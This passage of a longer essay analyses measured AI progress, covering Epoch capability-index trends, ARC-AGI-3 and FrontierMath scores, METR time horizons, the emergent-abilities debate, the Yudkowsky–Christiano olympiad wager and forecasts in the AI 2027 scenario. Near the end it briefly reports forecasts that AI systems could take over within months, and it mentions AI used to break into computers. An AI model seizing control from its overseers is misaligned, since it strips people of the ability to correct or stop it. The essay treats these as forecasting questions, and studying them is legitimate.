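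## What measured AI progress shows

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the closest AI measure to the long trends that AI Impacts searched for jumps. The index draws on more than fifty benchmarks, according to Globaia, a website that charts the data. Epoch sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to these two. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

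### One jump and a steeper line

| Model that set a record | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

The first six scores come from a table Epoch AI compiled from data of 1 September 2026. Astra's score comes from a later Epoch page, and Fable 5.2's comes from Globaia. The table leaves out some smaller records.

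From March 2023 to June 2024 the record rose by 3.8 points in 1.27 years, or 3.0 points a year. Twelve weeks later, OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. o1-mini, which scored higher, raised the record by 6.6 points. That gain would have taken 2.2 years at the earlier rate but took 0.23, so by AI Impacts' method the discontinuity was about two years, or about 1.7 years using o1-preview's slightly lower score.

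The estimate depends heavily on GPT-4, which The Decoder says was an outlier when it came out. It led the index for about a year, and progress measured from such a high starting point looks slow. Epoch also recalculates the index as it adds models, and in the version that Globaia charts, GPT-4 scores only 122. With that score, the earlier rate would be 6.3 points a year, and the same 6.6-point rise would be a discontinuity of about ten months.

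Epoch itself fits one straight line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to the rest. The reasoning line rises by about 14 points a year and the other by about 6. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other at 132.6. That jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. Over the next two years, the steeper slope added about 16 more points beyond the old trend, more than three times the size of the jump. By any of these estimates, the jump is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though that threshold suits slower trends better.

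Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration more carefully, by fitting eight kinds of curve to early data and checking how well each predicted later results. Two separate lines, with a one-off jump between them and the second two to three times steeper, did best on the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well. A fourth measure, based on machine-learning problems for which models get five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics. Progress may have accelerated less on messier work, whose results are harder to check.

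Even the date of the change is uncertain. In another analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, five months before anyone could use a reasoning model.

Progress then stayed close to the newer line for two years. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points more than GPT-5 and came out 1.07 years later, a rate of 16 points a year. The predicted score on Epoch's line for early September was 165.3, and Astra was about six weeks ahead of the line.

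Claude Fable 5.2 may depart further from the trend. The trend line gives 168.0 for 12 November, with a 90% prediction range of 164.5 to 174.1. The model's score of 174 is at the very top of that range, about five months ahead of trend. But the score comes from the recalculated index, so it isn't strictly comparable with Epoch's September prediction. Globaia asks whether the rise is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb, but one score isn't enough to tell.

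Anthropic's unreleased models give some evidence that AI progress has accelerated. On the company's own version of the index, METR found that Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no change in the rate afterwards. thezvi notes that the public models alone could be read that way. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October 2026. When METR added other companies' models, however, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times, which could mean that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

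These gains have not given any company a lasting public lead. According to The Decoder, the top place changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and a model typically held it for about seven weeks. At 14 points a year, the gain over seven weeks is less than two points.

### One test beside the average of many

Scores on individual tests have risen much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently an AI agent learns unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, reported a best score of 0.50% in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* described it as easily the leader at the time. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. Over those six months, the ECI record rose only about 8 points, close to its usual pace.

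Part of the explanation is the way percentages behave. In the type of formula Epoch uses to compare tests, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Equal steps in ability then produce very unequal steps in the score.

| *a*(θ − *b*) | Score |
|---|---|
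| −5 | 0.7% |
| −3 | 5% |
| −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

On this scale, the ARC-AGI-3 records are −5.3 in March, −0.8 in July and 0.5 in September. A steady rise between March and September would have produced a score of about 30% in late July, almost exactly what Opus 5 got. Three scores are too few to prove that progress was steady, and the formula fits only loosely because scores also depend on efficiency. But the records could have risen from almost zero to most of the test without a sudden jump in ability.

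The way people choose tests also exaggerates the effect. Researchers usually write a new test because models do well on the old ones, so they pick problems that current models fail. They lose interest once scores approach 100%. Most of a test's published results therefore come from the period when scores are rising fastest. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives Claude Opus 4.5 less than 10%, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Fable 5 88%. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are less than four points apart, or about three months of progress.

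Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize measured Astra's 62.7% with its standard harness, which it uses for like-for-like comparisons. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps in view. In terms of the formula, changing the harness moved the score from 0.5 to 6.9, more than all the progress since March. The difference between March's 0.50% and 99.9% therefore reflects a change of harness as well as a change of model.

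An average can also hide a jump. If a model goes from 10% to 60% on one of fifty tests and stays the same on the rest, its plain average rises by only one point. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for Astra. On a programming test, Fable 5.2 improved on its predecessor by much less, from 56.3% to 69.9%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi doesn't consider it appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model, for most everyday purposes. So a robotics engineer may have seen a jump in November that someone who uses AI to draft letters missed. A smooth ECI trend is good evidence against a jump in general ability, but it can't rule out a jump in a particular ability that matters more than the average,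 such as breaking into computers.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, called an ability "emergent" if smaller language models lacked it and larger ones had it. For example, small models got almost no arithmetic problems right, but scores rose sharply past a certain size. If this pattern was typical, nobody could predict a large model's abilities by extrapolating from smaller ones.

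In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford argued that most of these leaps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has ten digits and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If only a perfect answer counts, the model scores *p*¹⁰ on average.

| Accuracy per digit | Perfect ten-digit answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
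| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves smoothly in the first column, but a researcher who records only the second would see no progress for a long time and then a sudden jump. More than 90% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. When the Stanford group gave partial credit, the curves became much smoother.

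This was a good answer to the claim that large models acquire abilities suddenly, though in 2024 researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI still found thresholds on some tests with smoother scoring. It is a weaker answer for people who use the models, because a ten-digit sum with one wrong digit is useless to an accountant, just as an aeroplane that could fly most of the way across the Atlantic was useless for crossing it. The smooth measure also provides warning only if somebody has thought to track it.

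### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI progress in a more familiar unit, the time tasks take people. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and has AI agents try the same tasks. It then fits a curve to how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The agent itself may need much less time.

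The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) compares the best models of two successive Decembers, between which the horizon rose fourfold, from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes.

The estimated growth rate depends on the starting date.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
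|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | About 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023 | 129 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, as METR estimated in January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |

If the rate in the last row held, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about 200 hours in a year, compared with 40 hours at the rate in the first row. METR has also changed its set of tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. Epoch's analysis of the same series found only a 40% acceleration, starting in October 2024. There is fairly good evidence that growth sped up, but much less evidence about its current rate.

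The length of task an AI can handle depends as much on the required success rate as on the date. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. If the same curve holds at higher success rates, the 95% horizon would be about two minutes. The 50% horizon may be the relevant figure for an employer who can easily check the work, but an employer who can't may need the 95% horizon.

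METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because its test set contains few tasks that long. If a model succeeds on most of those, the task length at which it would succeed half the time lies beyond nearly all the data, and small differences in its results change the estimate a lot. Suppose there are 20 eight-hour tasks and success falls with length as steeply as it did for Opus 4.5. A model that solves 13 of them would have a horizon of 23 hours, while one that solves 14 would have a horizon of 34. METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in spring 2026. Progress since then may have stayed on trend, sped up or slowed down, but the existing tasks can't show which.

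Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and argues that the horizons were misleading even within METR's range. Tests need tasks that a machine can mark, which excludes much of the messiness of ordinary work. In data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, Naam finds that it completes much shorter tasks than forecasters had projected. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's internal research tasks also grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. He had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration, but his objection is serious. The horizon for real work may be shorter than the horizon on tests by a constant factor, which would delay effects by a fixed time, or the gap may keep widening, as Naam believes.

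### A wager on mathematics

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a near-term question on which their theories led to different predictions. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. Yudkowsky put the probability that AI would be able to win a gold medal by the end of 2025 at more than 16%, and Christiano put it at less than 8%. Christiano also gave a probability of less than 4% that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests.

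At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. The contest's own markers graded Google's answers, and former medallists graded OpenAI's. Both systems solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which was the hardest. Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better than Christiano's on whether an AI would win gold, but worse on whether one would solve the hardest problem.

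The gold medal was about twice as likely by Yudkowsky's odds as by Christiano's, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by about two to one on this evidence alone. That is a modest shift, and it mainly concerns the speed of progress. Google's systems had reached silver level the year before, scoring 28, one point below gold, although they took up to three days on some problems. Christiano could still be right that progress is gradual, even though AI reached gold earlier than he expected.

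According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said in November 2026 that AI was on pace for very rapid progress very soon, and that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they had seen no good scenarios that followed events all the way through.

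In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 by publication and that other team members had later estimates, so the year in the title was not their best guess. He suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. If the team was well calibrated, events would probably unfold more slowly than the scenario describes.

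In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025 in its scenario AI 2027. Averaged across the measurable predictions, progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed two years after publication would take about three. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

Nine months later, the group concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that the AI-driven speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled, mostly because of AI. All six writers now expected an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest of the six, with a 50% chance by the end of 2028.

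The first grade averages many predictions, while the second concerns one quantity at one company, which METR could estimate only roughly. If Anthropic's pace had risen by 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2 times, compared with the 1.7 the group used. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate needs far more and better evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

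Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their older method, forecasting from time horizons, has "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows which horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers. *AI 2027* has described the direction of events well, but its most important dates remain untested.

### Capability and use

AI use has spread through the economy much more gradually than AI scores have risen. In US Census Bureau surveys, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, 6 percentage points a year, half of firms would use AI in early 2031. Over the same eight months, the ECI record rose by more than 9 points, twice as much as in the 15 months after GPT-4.

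The share of firms using AI is a crude measure, since a company that drafts one advertisement with AI counts as much as one that uses it for most of its programming. Revenue better reflects how much people use AI and what they will pay for it. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) finds that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

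This acceleration may come largely from the faster-growing company earning a larger share of total revenue. Todd notes that OpenAI has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one firm starts with revenue of 9 and triples it every year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total rises from 10 to 37, then 181, then 1,243. The total grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold, although neither firm has sped up. Hanson's eras of growth work in the same way. Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue.

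*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the main argument that slow adoption will limit AI's effects. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products, deciding to adopt them, and the longer process in which organisations and laws adjust. A new model can speed up the first stage without speeding up the others much. Hospitals and banks need evidence that a system is safe, and firms have to change how they work, as factories did when they switched to electric motors. They therefore expect the large economic effects to take decades. They also doubt that developers can skip the slow stages, because AI systems must learn much of what they need from real use, and people won't allow experiments in dangerous settings to go faster than they can be made safe.

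Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI is spreading faster than the older technologies did, partly because doctors, lawyers and programmers start using it without waiting for their institutions to approve. They also argued that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the reorganising itself. Most importantly, in their scenario AI transforms research inside AI companies before it transforms the rest of the economy.

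The Census figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of ordinary firms, but they are weak evidence about AI that could replace a whole worker, since no firm has been able to buy it. Slow adoption also gives little protection against criminals who use AI to break into computers, because these criminals don't need a regulator's approval and can attack victims who haven't adopted AI.

Slow adoption can make the eventual change feel more sudden. Transformer reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was finding that better models made little difference to the average ChatGPT user, because existing models already answered that user's questions well enough. The large gains were in programming agents, which most people never see. Someone who judges AI by its answers to everyday questions could see no improvement for two years and then encounter a system that does their job, even though AI's scores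 had risen at every step.
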